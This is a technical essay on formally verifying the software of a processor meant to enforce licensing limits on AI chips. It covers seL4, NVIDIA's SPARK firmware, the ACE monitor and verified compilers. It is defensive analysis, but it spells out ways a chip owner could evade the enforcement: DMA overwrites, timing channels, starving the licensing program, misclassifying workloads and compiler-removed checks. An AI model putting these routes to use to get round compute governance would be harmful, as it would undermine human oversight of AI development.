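
The Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The virtual-memory entry is less obvious. The developers proved that the kernel meets a list of conditions, but the prover cannot check whether the list is complete.

Address translation is among the assumptions because it is hard to model. Processors keep recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and the kernel has to clear old ones when it withdraws access to a page. The thesis *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation* explains that in a faithful model, even a simple memory read changes the program's state, which greatly complicates the proof. It also says that all the major verified kernels assumed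 correct TLB management.

In July 2026, the Foundation fixed two bugs that affected verified configurations. The proofs assume that cache maintenance and context switching work, so they did not rule out either bug. The first let a program on 32-bit Arm crash the whole system by mapping a frame, removing the page table that the mapping depended on, and then asking the kernel to do cache maintenance on the frame. The kernel faulted because it did not check whether the frame was still mapped. The second bug let one thread overwrite a register value belonging to another during a context switch in Arm's hypervisor mode, which supports virtual machines.

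The cache bug was in every earlier version of the affected kernels, and the Foundation rated it critical. But a program needed an unusual set of capabilities to trigger it, and the Microkit does not grant them. On a guarantee processor, the effect of a crash would depend on the interlock. The toy licensing program stops the chip by storing a 0, so if the kernel crashed first, the chip would run forever. An interlock that required fresh permission every second would halt the chip instead. A designer can therefore prevent many kernel failures from undermining enforcement without proving anything more about the kernel.

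People are now searching these unproved areas more thoroughly. The next major release, seL4 17.0.0, followed an audit of the unproved code in verified configurations and fixes to unverified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. The announcement mentions no flaw in the proved code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described attacks that an unreleased AI model had found against unverified systems. One took over Linux machines remotely without any action by the user. An attacker with a similar model would presumably search the same unproved seL4 code that the auditors did.

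### Verified configurations in 2026

The Foundation's table of configurations, updated with Proofcraft's announcements from the summer of 2026, looks like this.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
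| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| Arm, MCS | In progress | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

For some of these configurations, a separate tool also checks the compiled binary against the C code.

For 64-bit RISC-V, which looks like the natural choice for an open guarantee processor, seL4's proofs cover only the HiFive board. The kernel also runs on open-source RISC-V designs such as CVA6 and Rocket, but the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists no proof configuration for them. Arm has broader coverage, with verification support now available for all Arm platforms on which seL4 runs, according to the foundation's *Development Roadmap*. A team that wanted a processor design it could inspect and a kernel proof that applied to it would have to extend the proofs first.

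A designer currently has to choose between strict time budgets and proofs of isolation. The MCS version of seL4 can limit how much processor time each program uses. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20 percent of the processor's time. A guarantee processor could use such budgets to stop a flood of network traffic from crowding out the rule checker. However, the proof of MCS covers functional correctness, while the RISC-V integrity and confidentiality theorems apply only to the version without MCS. In that version, the designer could give the rule checker a higher priority than the network stack, or its own fixed time slots.

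A budget helps only if the kernel itself responds in time. Heiser reports that researchers have calculated the kernel's worst-case execution time, the longest any kernel call can take, for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores. They did this earlier for an old Arm processor, but Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings the calculation needs.

seL4 can also run on several cores, with one kernel that uses a lock to stop the cores from interfering with one another, but nobody has verified that version. Measurements described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) found that the locking can add about 50 percent to the cost of critical operations. Proofcraft is working on an alternative, called a multikernel, that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The roadmap schedules its proofs for the third quarter of 2028. The same roadmap put the MCS proof in the third quarter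 of 2027, and Proofcraft finished it for RISC-V more than a year early, so the date may be cautious.

Timing channels are further from being solved. When the key service reads memory, it leaves traces in the processor's cache. If the network stack runs next, it can time its own reads, and the slow ones can show which parts of memory the key service used. If the encryption routine is carelessly written, that could be enough to recover the key.

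*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes the countermeasures, which seL4's developers call time protection. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the larger, shared cache. At every switch between domains, it also clears the smaller caches and other leftover state inside the core, then waits until a fixed amount of time has passed so that the time spent clearing doesn't leak information.

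Researchers have built this defence against timing channels for Arm, x86 and RISC-V, but they are still working on the proof. The proof will depend on the processor having suitable instructions for clearing its internal state, as Sison (2026) notes in a related paper. Until the proof is finished, the designer could protect the signing key by keeping it in separate hardware. The rule that stops the chip is less exposed to timing channels because it relies on integrity, and a timing channel does not let anyone change memory.

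### The HACMS experiments

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the programme behind Davidad's claim that people can build systems "completely free of exploitable bugs in the software domain".

According to people who ran or worked on the programme, its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team found the original systems easy to break into, and engineers then rebuilt much of the software. On the helicopter's mission computer, they used seL4 to separate the important functions from a Linux virtual machine that handled a camera.

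The red team had six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter and started with control of that virtual machine, which is more than most real attackers would have. It tried to break out and disrupt the rest of the aircraft but failed. In a 2017 flight test, attacks from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

These results are impressive, but they support a narrower claim than Davidad's. The virtual machine ran ordinary Linux, and nobody thought it was free of exploitable bugs. The engineers had contained those bugs, which made them much less useful to an attacker. The exercise was also only a test, so it could not show that no flaws remained.

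The cache bug from 2026 is a reason for caution about the stronger claim. It was in seL4's code for 32-bit Arm during the HACMS years and went unfixed for many years afterwards. Attackers may never have been able to reach it on the vehicles, since they would have needed the right capabilities. But until it was fixed, some programs could have used it to crash a kernel that had a proof of functional correctness.

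In the talk, Davidad also makes a more careful and more plausible version of the claim, that defenders win when both attackers and defenders are as capable as they could be. The Foundation believes that seL4's assumptions about software could all be removed in principle, and seL4's developers once verified an earlier version of the start-up code down to an executable specification. HACMS is encouraging evidence that this approach works, but it does not show that anyone has completed the work.

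In 2021, DARPA also invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that seL4 defeated every attack. The owner of an AI chip would be in a stronger position than those hackers or the HACMS red team, because the owner could keep the device for years, restart it at will, and attack the circuits as well as the software. Davidad excludes electromagnetic and supply-chain attacks from the claim and considers it less clear that engineers can stop physical attacks.

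### Drivers and direct memory access

Drivers on seL4 are ordinary programs. A faulty driver for a simple device, such as a timer, can break that device but cannot corrupt the kernel. On some architectures, though, a write to a read-only device register can halt the whole system. The seL4 Foundation says that a driver with access to such registers needs either a proof or a verified program that checks its writes.

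A device with direct memory access is far more dangerous than one without it. To receive a packet, a network driver writes the physical address of an empty buffer into one of the card's registers, and the card later copies the packet to that address. If an attacker controls the driver, they can instead supply the address of a page table or of the kernel's code. The card then overwrites it with a packet whose contents the attacker chose. This write bypasses the memory-management unit. The attacker would then control the whole machine, even though seL4 would not have violated its specification.

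In the design above, the table gives the network stack no capability for the enable register, but a card with direct memory access could give the attacker indirect access to it by changing the page tables. The network stack is therefore as sensitive as the rule checker.

The usual remedy is an IOMMU, hardware that checks devices' memory accesses as the memory-management unit checks those of programs. Heiser argues that with an IOMMU, even an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine cannot compromise the rest of the system. This is a claim about the design, since no verified configuration covers the IOMMU. Researchers at UNSW are working on a clean model of how seL4 should support one. Running Linux drivers in virtual machines is also difficult on RISC-V, because the main version of seL4 does not yet support the hypervisor extension.

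An AI chip makes the problem worse because the accelerator, the network card and probably the encryption engine all move data by themselves. A guarantee processor could hardly copy all the data for them. A network card that handles 800 gigabits a second moves 100 gigabytes a second, while a 64-bit core that copied 8 bytes every cycle at 1 gigahertz would move only 8 gigabytes a second.

The core does not need to touch most of that data, though. A designer could give it memory that no other device can reach, and pass it licences, counter readings and other small messages through device registers. The assumption about direct memory access would then hold because of how the chip is wired. Even the 30-megabyte log from a cluster of a million chips would take less than half a second to read this way, if each 8-byte read took 100 cycles. That would be fast enough for an occasional check but too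 slow for a log attached to every transfer, so the interlock hardware would have to add up the entries, and someone would then have to verify that hardware.

The other option is to verify the drivers. LionsOS, an operating system that Trustworthy Systems is building on seL4, has a 569-line Ethernet driver for a chip whose Linux driver has 4,775 lines. Heiser says early experiments with automatic proof tools on components about the size of the LionsOS driver look promising. According to the summit abstracts, the company Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team also had to write a model of the device, which it worked out from the datasheet for similar Intel hardware.

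That model is the weak point, because a driver that follows the datasheet can still fail if the datasheet is wrong. In another of the abstracts, Liam Murphy of UNSW warns that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. Murphy's group instead derives its device models from the hardware's source code, which is available because the chip is open source. A team would need NVIDIA's design files to do the same for an NVIDIA accelerator.

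## NVIDIA's separation kernel and the ACE security monitor

NVIDIA has those design files, and it already ships chips that run privileged code with machine-checked proofs. Most of these proofs show that the code never makes errors such as writing past the end of an array, which is a narrower property than seL4's functional correctness. IBM researchers have proved a related property for part of ACE, an open-source security monitor for RISC-V. Narrower proofs take less work, which matters for firmware that might change every three months.

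### The control processors inside NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA's chips contain many small processors that manage memory, displays, power and security. The company began replacing its older design, called Falcon, with RISC-V cores in 2016. A chip now typically has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, and NVIDIA shipped its billionth in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025).

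The cores belong to a reusable subsystem called Peregrine, which also has its own security hardware and an engine for direct memory access. More than 30 control applications share the same Peregrine software, which includes a separation kernel. The kernel divides a processor into partitions so that programs can run without interfering with one another. For example, one partition could run code certified to the strictest automotive safety level while another runs uncertified code.

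The most powerful of these applications is the GPU System Processor (GSP). The driver on the host computer sends it high-level commands, which it turns into writes to the chip's control registers. RISC-V International says that the GSP "has full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* states that GPUs with a GSP use the GSP firmware by default.

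flexHEG's designers are interested in reusing such processors because of this reach. The licensing program could read a usage counter and stop the chip without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with purpose-built flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other accelerators in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. New firmware could reach chips already in data centres, but it would have to rely on whatever physical security they have.

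The GSP's reach also makes it a risky place to run the licensing program. Its main firmware is a resource manager that takes commands from the host, which the chip's owner controls. If the resource manager and the licensing program ran in separate partitions, the kernel would have to stop the resource manager from writing to the enable register, either directly or indirectly, such as through a direct-memory-access engine. A less busy core on the chip might be a better choice if it could access the counter and the register.

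The owner cannot simply install different firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how, on recent chips, a separate security processor starts from read-only memory and checks the signature on a second program, which then checks and loads the resource manager. NVIDIA has applied formal methods to some of its start-up code, where they are especially useful because code in read-only memory can't be patched after manufacture.

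### How SPARK turns a contract into a proof

NVIDIA writes this code in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features with ambiguous behaviour. The programmer gives each procedure a contract. Its precondition must hold whenever another part of the program calls the procedure, and its postcondition must hold when the procedure finishes. A procedure that adds newly performed operations to a running total could look like this:

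```ada
type Count is range 0 .. 10**18;

procedure Add_Usage (Total : in out Count; Ops : in Count)
  with Pre  => Total <= Count'Last - Ops,
       Post => Total = Total'Old + Ops
is
begin
   Total := Total + Ops;
end Add_Usage;
```

`Count'Last` is the largest value the type allows, 10^18, and `Total'Old` is the total before the call. SPARK's tools go through the procedure and generate a proof obligation for everything that could go wrong. For the addition, the result has to fit the type:

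Total ≤ 10^18 − Ops ⟹ 0 ≤ Total + Ops ≤ 10^18

The postcondition requires the new total to equal the old total plus Ops. The tools pass each obligation to automatic solvers, which prove it by showing that no values would make it false. Both proofs are immediate here. If the programmer left out the precondition, the first proof would fail, because adding one operation to a total of 10^18 would exceed the limit of the type.

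For every call to `Add_Usage`, the tools must also prove that the precondition holds at that point. They can therefore check each procedure separately, using only the contracts of the procedures it calls. Larger programs require more manual work. For example, a programmer usually has to write an invariant for a loop, because the solvers cannot determine how many times it will run.

The first obligation comes from the rules of the language, so the tools would generate it even if the programmer had written no postcondition. Proving all such obligations establishes the absence of run-time errors, which means that no input that satisfies the preconditions can cause an overflow, a division by zero or an access outside an array. Proving functional correctness also requires someone to write postconditions that fully describe what the code should do. Without the postcondition in this example, the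 tools would still detect a minus sign typed in place of the plus, because the total could fall below 0, but they would not detect a procedure that left the total unchanged.

SPARK programs can also call code in C or assembly. Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* quotes NVIDIA as explaining that the tools prove the foreign code's precondition holds, but engineers have to test its postcondition. If the licensing program used an assembly routine to write to the enable register, the program's proof would assume that the register held 0 afterwards.

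### What NVIDIA has proved about which code

The most detailed public account is *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, based on interviews with NVIDIA's engineers. NVIDIA started with a trial in late 2018, in which a small team took three months to convert nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK. One of the programs was a root of trust for several other security processors. By mid-2022, more than fifty developers had trained in SPARK.

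The engineers report different levels of proof for different code.

| Code | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Root-of-trust applications | Proof that the code conforms to its specification |
| Isolation kernel for an embedded operating system | Functional proof of critical portions |
| Secure boot and firmware update | Absence of run-time errors |
| Boot ROM and secure monitor | Use of SPARK, with no specific level of proof given |

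AdaCore does not say whether the isolation kernel is the one in Peregrine. NVIDIA's Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic presented the Peregrine kernel at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that NVIDIA wrote the kernel and the boot ROM in SPARK and that automatic tools rule out run-time errors. Another summary of the talk, Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), calls the kernel "formally verified", which could mean either kind of proof.

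The evidence indicates that much of this code is free of run-time errors and that some parts have functional proofs. It does not establish that the whole kernel keeps its partitions apart, which seL4's integrity theorem does establish for programs running on seL4. This matters because a kernel can break isolation without any run-time error. For example, it could write a valid but wrong page number into a permission table and give the resource manager access to the enable register. Petrie and Aarne base their remark about NVIDIA's verified security logic on the AdaCore case study, so it supports no stronger conclusion.

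The narrower property still prevents many attacks. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at NVIDIA, estimates that about 70 percent of common vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. Xu expected development to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay only "a minor annoyance" when the team chose small, well-isolated components. Cameron Buschardt, another NVIDIA engineer, compared SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C and saw no loss of speed. The proofs had shown that the run-time checks could never fail, so the program did not need them.

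NVIDIA and AdaCore have also used SPARK to build a library for device attestation, in which a device provides trustworthy evidence of its identity and security properties. The library has to parse structured messages from other machines. A guarantee processor would need to handle both attestation and parsing, so the library may be the closest existing code to its network-facing part.

Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov, both of NVIDIA, also tried to break the company's firmware written in SPARK, and described the attempt at the DEF CON conference in 2021. According to AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021), they decompiled the firmware's binary and ended up finding a vulnerability in the RISC-V ISA. The result is encouraging for the SPARK code, but a source-code proof could not have protected the firmware from a flaw in the ISA.

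NVIDIA supplements SPARK with processor hardware that tags blocks of memory to catch invalid accesses and restricts where a program can jump. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025) mentions CHERI-like designs among future options.

### Why outsiders cannot check the proofs

To check a SPARK proof, an outsider needs the source code, the contracts, the tools, and evidence that the binary on the chip came from that source. NVIDIA distributes the GSP's main firmware only as binaries. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the files for three generations of graphics cards came to 62 megabytes. An outsider can confirm that NVIDIA signed such a file, but the signature doesn't show which parts have proofs or what those proofs establish.

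According to AdaCore, NVIDIA has published the process it follows when using SPARK for DriveOS, its automotive operating system. A regulator could use that document to judge the company's methods, but not to rerun a proof about a GPU. Outsiders can also test the finished chips, which can uncover flaws but cannot confirm that a proof exists. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes experiments on the start-up and data-protection mechanisms, including a search for leaks through untrusted interfaces. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

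A national regulator could perhaps inspect the source code under a confidentiality agreement. An agreement between rival states would be harder to support, because a company in one of them would hold both the source and the signing keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in a dedicated block of the chip whose design the manufacturer could publish. NVIDIA could take a smaller step by publishing the separation kernel with its contracts and keeping the resource manager closed.

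### The ACE security monitor

ACE doesn't have this secrecy problem because its source code is public. Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (*ACE*, 2025) designed it for confidential computing, which protects a program from whoever controls the rest of the machine's software. Chip governance needs similar protection because the licensing program has to run on hardware that a possible attacker owns.

A hypervisor starts and schedules virtual machines, and it can normally read their memory. ACE puts a security monitor, about 8,000 lines of Rust, beneath the hypervisor in the processor's most privileged mode. At start-up, the monitor divides memory into an ordinary region and a confidential region, then sets the hardware to keep the hypervisor out of the confidential one. The division stays fixed while the system runs, which can waste memory but makes the system easier to reason about.

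The hypervisor can make three calls to manage protected virtual machines: promote, run and destroy. The full RISC-V standard for confidential computing has 18 more. To protect the licensing program, the hypervisor would load it in an ordinary virtual machine and call the monitor to promote that machine. The monitor would copy the program into confidential memory, compare its hash with the expected value in an encrypted file, and let it run only if the two matched. The check works without a network connection.

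Promotion is the riskiest call, because the monitor has to read page tables that an attacker may have written. If one entry pointed to a confidential page containing a signing key, a monitor that didn't check addresses would copy the key into the attacker's own virtual machine. In ACE, confidential and ordinary addresses have different Rust types, and the monitor checks every address it receives. If a programmer forgets the check, the code does not compile.

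The monitor also must not give the same confidential page to two virtual machines. It represents each page by a page token, a Rust object that only one part of the program can own at a time. To assign a page, the monitor transfers ownership of the page's token, and the compiler rejects any later attempt to use the token through its previous owner.

### What the ACE proof covers

Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety only for ordinary Rust code. Programmers mark the rest as "unsafe", usually because it handles raw memory or hardware registers. ACE has 55 unsafe blocks totaling about 240 lines, or 3 percent of its code. A mistake in any of them could break memory safety in the rest of the code.

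Ozga and colleagues therefore use a tool called RefinedRust to prove that the unsafe code is sound. An engineer annotates the code with conditions much like SPARK's contracts. RefinedRust then translates both into Rocq, an interactive theorem prover formerly called Coq, and tries to complete the proof automatically. If it fails, a person adds hints. Rocq's small proof checker examines every step, so ACE's proofs depend less on the correctness of automatic tools than SPARK's do.

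For example, the main invariant of a page token is that it exclusively owns the memory of its page. One of the token's functions uses unsafe code to read a word from the page, but first checks that the word is properly aligned and lies inside the page. In a 4,096-byte page with 8-byte words, the last position it can read is 4,088. The proof has to show that no ordinary Rust code can make this function read outside the page, whatever position it passes. After that, the page allocator and other code can use tokens without a new proof about raw memory.

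By May 2025, the team had proved memory safety for a core part of the monitor. Proofs for the rest of the code and for security properties, such as the confidentiality of a virtual machine's data, were still in progress. The monitor shares the most privileged mode with OpenSBI, a library of standard RISC-V firmware written in C. A memory error in OpenSBI could presumably corrupt the monitor's data even if the monitor's Rust code is memory-safe.

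The team chose its methods because it expected the code to change often. An automatic system reruns the proofs whenever someone edits the code and rejects the edit if a proof fails. Ozga and colleagues say that an earlier proof about Arm's equivalent of the monitor covered only one early version of the code and would be hard to update.

All the software that runs on the hardware depends on assumptions about it. *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) lists eight hardware axioms for the general design that ACE follows. One is that the hardware can block both processors and devices from accessing confidential memory. Another is that the processor can erase every trace of one program's execution before it runs the next, which is close to what seL4's time protection needs.

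The test board for ACE, a SiFive P550, apparently failed to meet two of the eight requirements. It lacked the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory, so a device with direct memory access could probably have reached the confidential region. It also had no root of trust to supply a secret for attestation, so the researchers wrote a fixed key into the software. These shortcuts are reasonable in a prototype, but an attacker who owned the chip could exploit either one. ACE's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

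### Memory-safe code that enforces the wrong rule

Suppose the licensing program runs in a protected virtual machine on ACE and the chip's owner controls the hypervisor. If all the planned proofs succeeded, the owner could not read the program's keys or change its copy of the limit. But the hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs, and the 2023 design explicitly excludes denial of service. The owner could keep the licensing program waiting forever, so it would never store the 0. ACE would therefore need an interlock that requires regular permission, whereas seL4 can reserve processor time for the program.

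A bug in the program's logic could let the chip keep running even if the program got all the time it needed. Suppose the code that merges two usage logs keeps the lower count for each chip instead of the higher one. If one log records 2,000 operations for a chip and an older copy records 500, the merged log will show 500, and training can continue past the limit. Proofs of memory safety and of the absence of run-time errors would not rule out this bug, because the program stays within its memory and causes no run-time error.

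A functional proof could catch the mistake. If A(i) and B(i) are the two counts for chip i, and M(i) is the merged count, the postcondition is:

M(i) = max(A(i), B(i)) for every chip i

SPARK and RefinedRust can both express such a condition. The faulty code would violate it, with the values 2,000 and 500 as a counterexample.

Whether these methods catch the 32-bit counter that wraps back to 0 depends on the type the programmer chooses and the property the team decides to prove. If the counter has a SPARK type with a fixed range, like `Count` above, the solvers would report that it could exceed the range. Ada also has types that wrap around by design, and with one of those the proof would succeed. Rust normally lets counters wrap in finished programs, and wrapping does not violate memory safety.

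A functional proof would not help if the postcondition described the wrong rule. Petrie and Aarne list this as a threat, for instance when an owner finds a way to get a workload misclassified. If a rule capped training but exempted ordinary use of a finished model, a program could count every operation correctly and still classify some of the training as exempt. Ozga and colleagues (2023) leave this problem to expert auditors, who must judge whether the specification is sound and whether its mathematical version matches the written one.

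Memory safety makes the auditors' job easier, because they can concentrate on the rule instead of searching every line for misused pointers. But they would still be reading source code, while the chip runs a binary. Ozga and colleagues assume that the translation from Rust to machine code is correct, so a compiler error could remove the comparison with the licensed limit even if the source had passed every proof.

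## Verified compilers and checked binaries

The gap ACE leaves between source code and binary also affects proofs about C code. Such a proof uses a mathematical model of what C programs mean. If the compiler has a bug, or gives the code a different meaning from the model's, the chip can break the rule even though the theorem about the source is true.

### A check that a compiler may delete

Suppose the rule checker approves computing work in batches. The variable `used` is the number of operations so far, and `ops` is the number requested, which is never negative.

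```c
int may_run(int used, int ops, int limit) {
    if (used + ops < used)
        return 0;              /* the total overflowed */
    return used + ops <= limit;
}
```

A 32-bit sum can wrap around to a negative number, which would pass the comparison with the limit. The first test is meant to catch this. However, the C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and reduce the test to `ops < 0`, which is never true here.

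If the limit is 2,147,483,500 operations and 2,147,483,000 have been used, a request for 1,000 more should be refused. On most processors, however, the sum of used and requested operations wraps to −2,147,483,296, which is below the limit, so the binary approves the request.

The compiler has no bug in this case. If the proof's model of C lets integers wrap, someone could prove `may_run` correct, but the theorem would not hold for the binary. If the model treats overflow as an error, the proof fails at the addition and the programmer has to write a safer test, such as `ops > limit - used`. seL4's developers took the stricter approach. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) lists the conditions that the C code must meet: integer operations don't overflow, pointers are aligned and not null, and the code follows C's rules about which types of pointer may refer to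 the same memory.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Compilers also have bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. These programs avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour, which two correct compilers could handle differently. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

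"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

The team had the most difficulty finding bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. After about six CPU-years of testing, it could find no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. The faults it had found earlier were in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads and simplifies the source code. CompCert had none of the optimisation bugs that the team found in all the other compilers.

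Ordinary compilers have since improved. In a later test described on Regehr's blog, a million random programs revealed no faults in CompCert 2.0 and one wrong-code bug in GCC, the compiler that seL4's developers use. Another million programs revealed no faults in GCC, Clang or CompCert 2.1. These results suggest that accidental compiler bugs rarely affect typical code, but such testing is unlikely to reveal a back door that activates only when the compiler processes one particular licensing program.

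Eide and Regehr, quoted in CompCert's manual, tested thirteen production compilers and found that each mishandled some accesses to volatile variables. This older result is more worrying for chip governance because the usage counter and the enable register are both volatile variables.

### CompCert's theorem

A verified compiler needs one proof, which covers every program it will ever compile. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, gives CompCert's main theorem. Let S be the source program, C the compiled code, and B(X) all the behaviours that X allows, as in the seL4 proofs. If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and no behaviour in B(S) goes wrong, then:

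B(C) ⊆ B(S)

The compiler's correctness theorem does not cover programs that go wrong, for example by writing past the end of an array. Someone therefore has to prove first that the source program never goes wrong.

A behaviour consists of the program's inputs, outputs and volatile accesses, in order, and whether and how the program ends. Any property of the source program's behaviour also holds for the compiled code. In the toy licensing program, the property could be that the program stores 0 to the enable register after every reading at or above the limit. The theorem covers this property because both the reading and the store are volatile accesses. It does not cover execution time or memory use, so the compiled program could store the 0 too late or run out of stack space before storing it.

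The proof works by induction on the structure of programs. A simple case is a compiler that translates arithmetic for a machine with a stack of numbers:

compile(a + b) = compile(a), compile(b), ADD

The claim is that the code for any expression puts its value on top of the stack and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged. If this holds for a and b, running the code for a and then b leaves both values on top of the stack, and ADD replaces them with their sum. The claim therefore holds for a + b, and by induction for expressions of any size. CompCert's manual dates the first proof of this kind to 1967.

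An optimising compiler for C has far more cases. CompCert translates C in 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each closer to the machine than the one before. Every pass has its own proof, and the 15 proofs chain together like the refinements in seL4. By 2011, the work had taken four person-years and 50,000 lines of Rocq.

The proof covers about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations. It starts after the compiler has read, type-checked and simplified the source. The parser has a separate proof, but the type-checking and simplification do not. An ordinary, unverified preprocessor runs before the parser.

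CompCert's proof stops at an abstract form of assembly code, so it doesn't cover the system's standard assembler and linker, which produce the executable. A linker error could, for instance, make the program read the licensed limit from the wrong address. AbsInt, a German software company, offers Valex, a tool that checks the finished executable against CompCert's assembly code.

Linking in code that CompCert did not compile also weakens the guarantee. According to CompCert's website, the theorem applies only to whole programs compiled entirely with CompCert, so it would not cover a rule checker that used a cryptography library compiled with GCC.

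### CakeML's proof down to machine code

CakeML closes both ends of this gap, but for a different language, a functional one based on Standard ML. Its developers verified the compiler in HOL4, a theorem prover related to Isabelle/HOL. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a compiler that translates program text into bytes of machine code for five architectures, including RISC-V. The parser, type checker and final instruction encoding all have proofs.

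The theorem guarantees that the binary behaves exactly like the source, except that it may stop at some point with an out-of-memory error. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a useless compiler, whose programs always ran out of memory at once, would also satisfy the theorem. CakeML clearly doesn't do this, but a rule checker could still run out of memory at a bad moment. The interlock would then have to halt the chip when the checker's permission expired.

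The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the program changes the program's memory. A network card with direct memory access could violate this assumption, just as it could violate seL4's.

CakeML's developers also used the compiler to compile itself inside HOL4, which produced a compiler binary with its own proof. This addresses Ken Thompson's attack because no unverified compiler can insert a back door. CompCert's developers, by contrast, use an ordinary compiler to turn their verified algorithms into an executable program. Because CakeML's proof covers the binary, its developers could also connect it to a proof about a small processor called Silver.

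However, CakeML is poorly suited to low-level code. Its garbage collector may pause the program at any allocation while it looks for free space. CakeML programs also have to call C code to access device registers, so the register write that halts the AI chip would happen outside the verified program.

### Pancake, a language for drivers

The seL4 researchers at UNSW and their collaborators designed Pancake to avoid these problems. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language, at a level between C and assembly, whose compiler reuses the later stages of CakeML's. Pancake has no garbage collection and no undefined behaviour. Its complete definition takes a few hundred lines of HOL4, whereas Rust still has no complete formal specification.

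Pancake treats each load or store to shared memory as an observable event, so the compiler's theorem covers writes to device registers. The compiler also calculates how much stack a program can need, and the developers proved that this amount is enough if every recursive call is the last step of its function.

The team tested Pancake on a driver for a 1-gigabit Ethernet card. One member, who had never verified software before, ported the driver from C and verified it in about three person-months. The proofs show, among other things, that the driver writes only permitted values to the card and does not lose packets. The verified driver used about 10 percent more processor time than the C version and handled the same traffic.

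These proofs do not yet form a single theorem. The team used an unverified program to translate the driver into the input language of a separate verification tool, and an unverified linker to join the binary to the rest of the system.

Another gap would matter more to a guarantee processor. The compiler's theorem covers a program that starts at its main function, but an operating system calls a driver's functions repeatedly as events arrive. Zhao and colleagues had added support for these repeated calls but had not yet extended the theorem to cover them. A rule checker activated to read the usage counter would probably run this way, so the theorem would not cover the code that decides whether to halt the chip.

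According to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme, Pancake is now mature enough for systems engineers to port C components to it. The release notes for CakeML version 3400 (2026) state that the compiler no longer links an unused garbage collector into every Pancake binary, so auditors have less code to account for.

### Matching seL4's binary to its source

seL4's developers chose a different remedy, called translation validation. They compile the kernel with unmodified GCC and then check that this particular binary matches the source. The compiler can have any number of bugs as long as none of them affected the kernel.

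The seL4 team did not use CompCert, partly because it produced slower code than GCC. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude, 2021) adds that industry prefers GCC. The two systems' proofs are also incompatible, because CompCert's is in Rocq, seL4's is in Isabelle/HOL, and they use different models of C. CompCert treats pointers and memory more abstractly, while a kernel often has to handle pointers as plain numbers.

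In translation validation, one tool converts the Isabelle model of the C code into a graph of simple steps. Another uses a HOL4 model of the processor's instructions to convert the binary into the same kind of graph. A third tool compares the two graphs one function at a time. For each function, it must show that the C and the binary, given equal inputs, produce equal outputs and leave memory in the same state, provided that the C version never reaches an error such as an overflow. The proofs about the source code must rule out those errors.

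Suppose a C function takes two unsigned 64-bit numbers, `used` and `limit`, and returns 0 if `used` has reached `limit` and 1 otherwise. On RISC-V, GCC could compile this to one instruction, `sltu a0, a0, a1`, which sets register a0 to 1 if its old value is less than a1 and to 0 if not. The tool asks an automatic solver whether all of these can be true at once:

- The inputs match: used = a0 and limit = a1.
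- The C result is 0 if used ≥ limit, and 1 otherwise.
- The binary's result is 1 if a0 < a1, and 0 otherwise.
- The two results differ.

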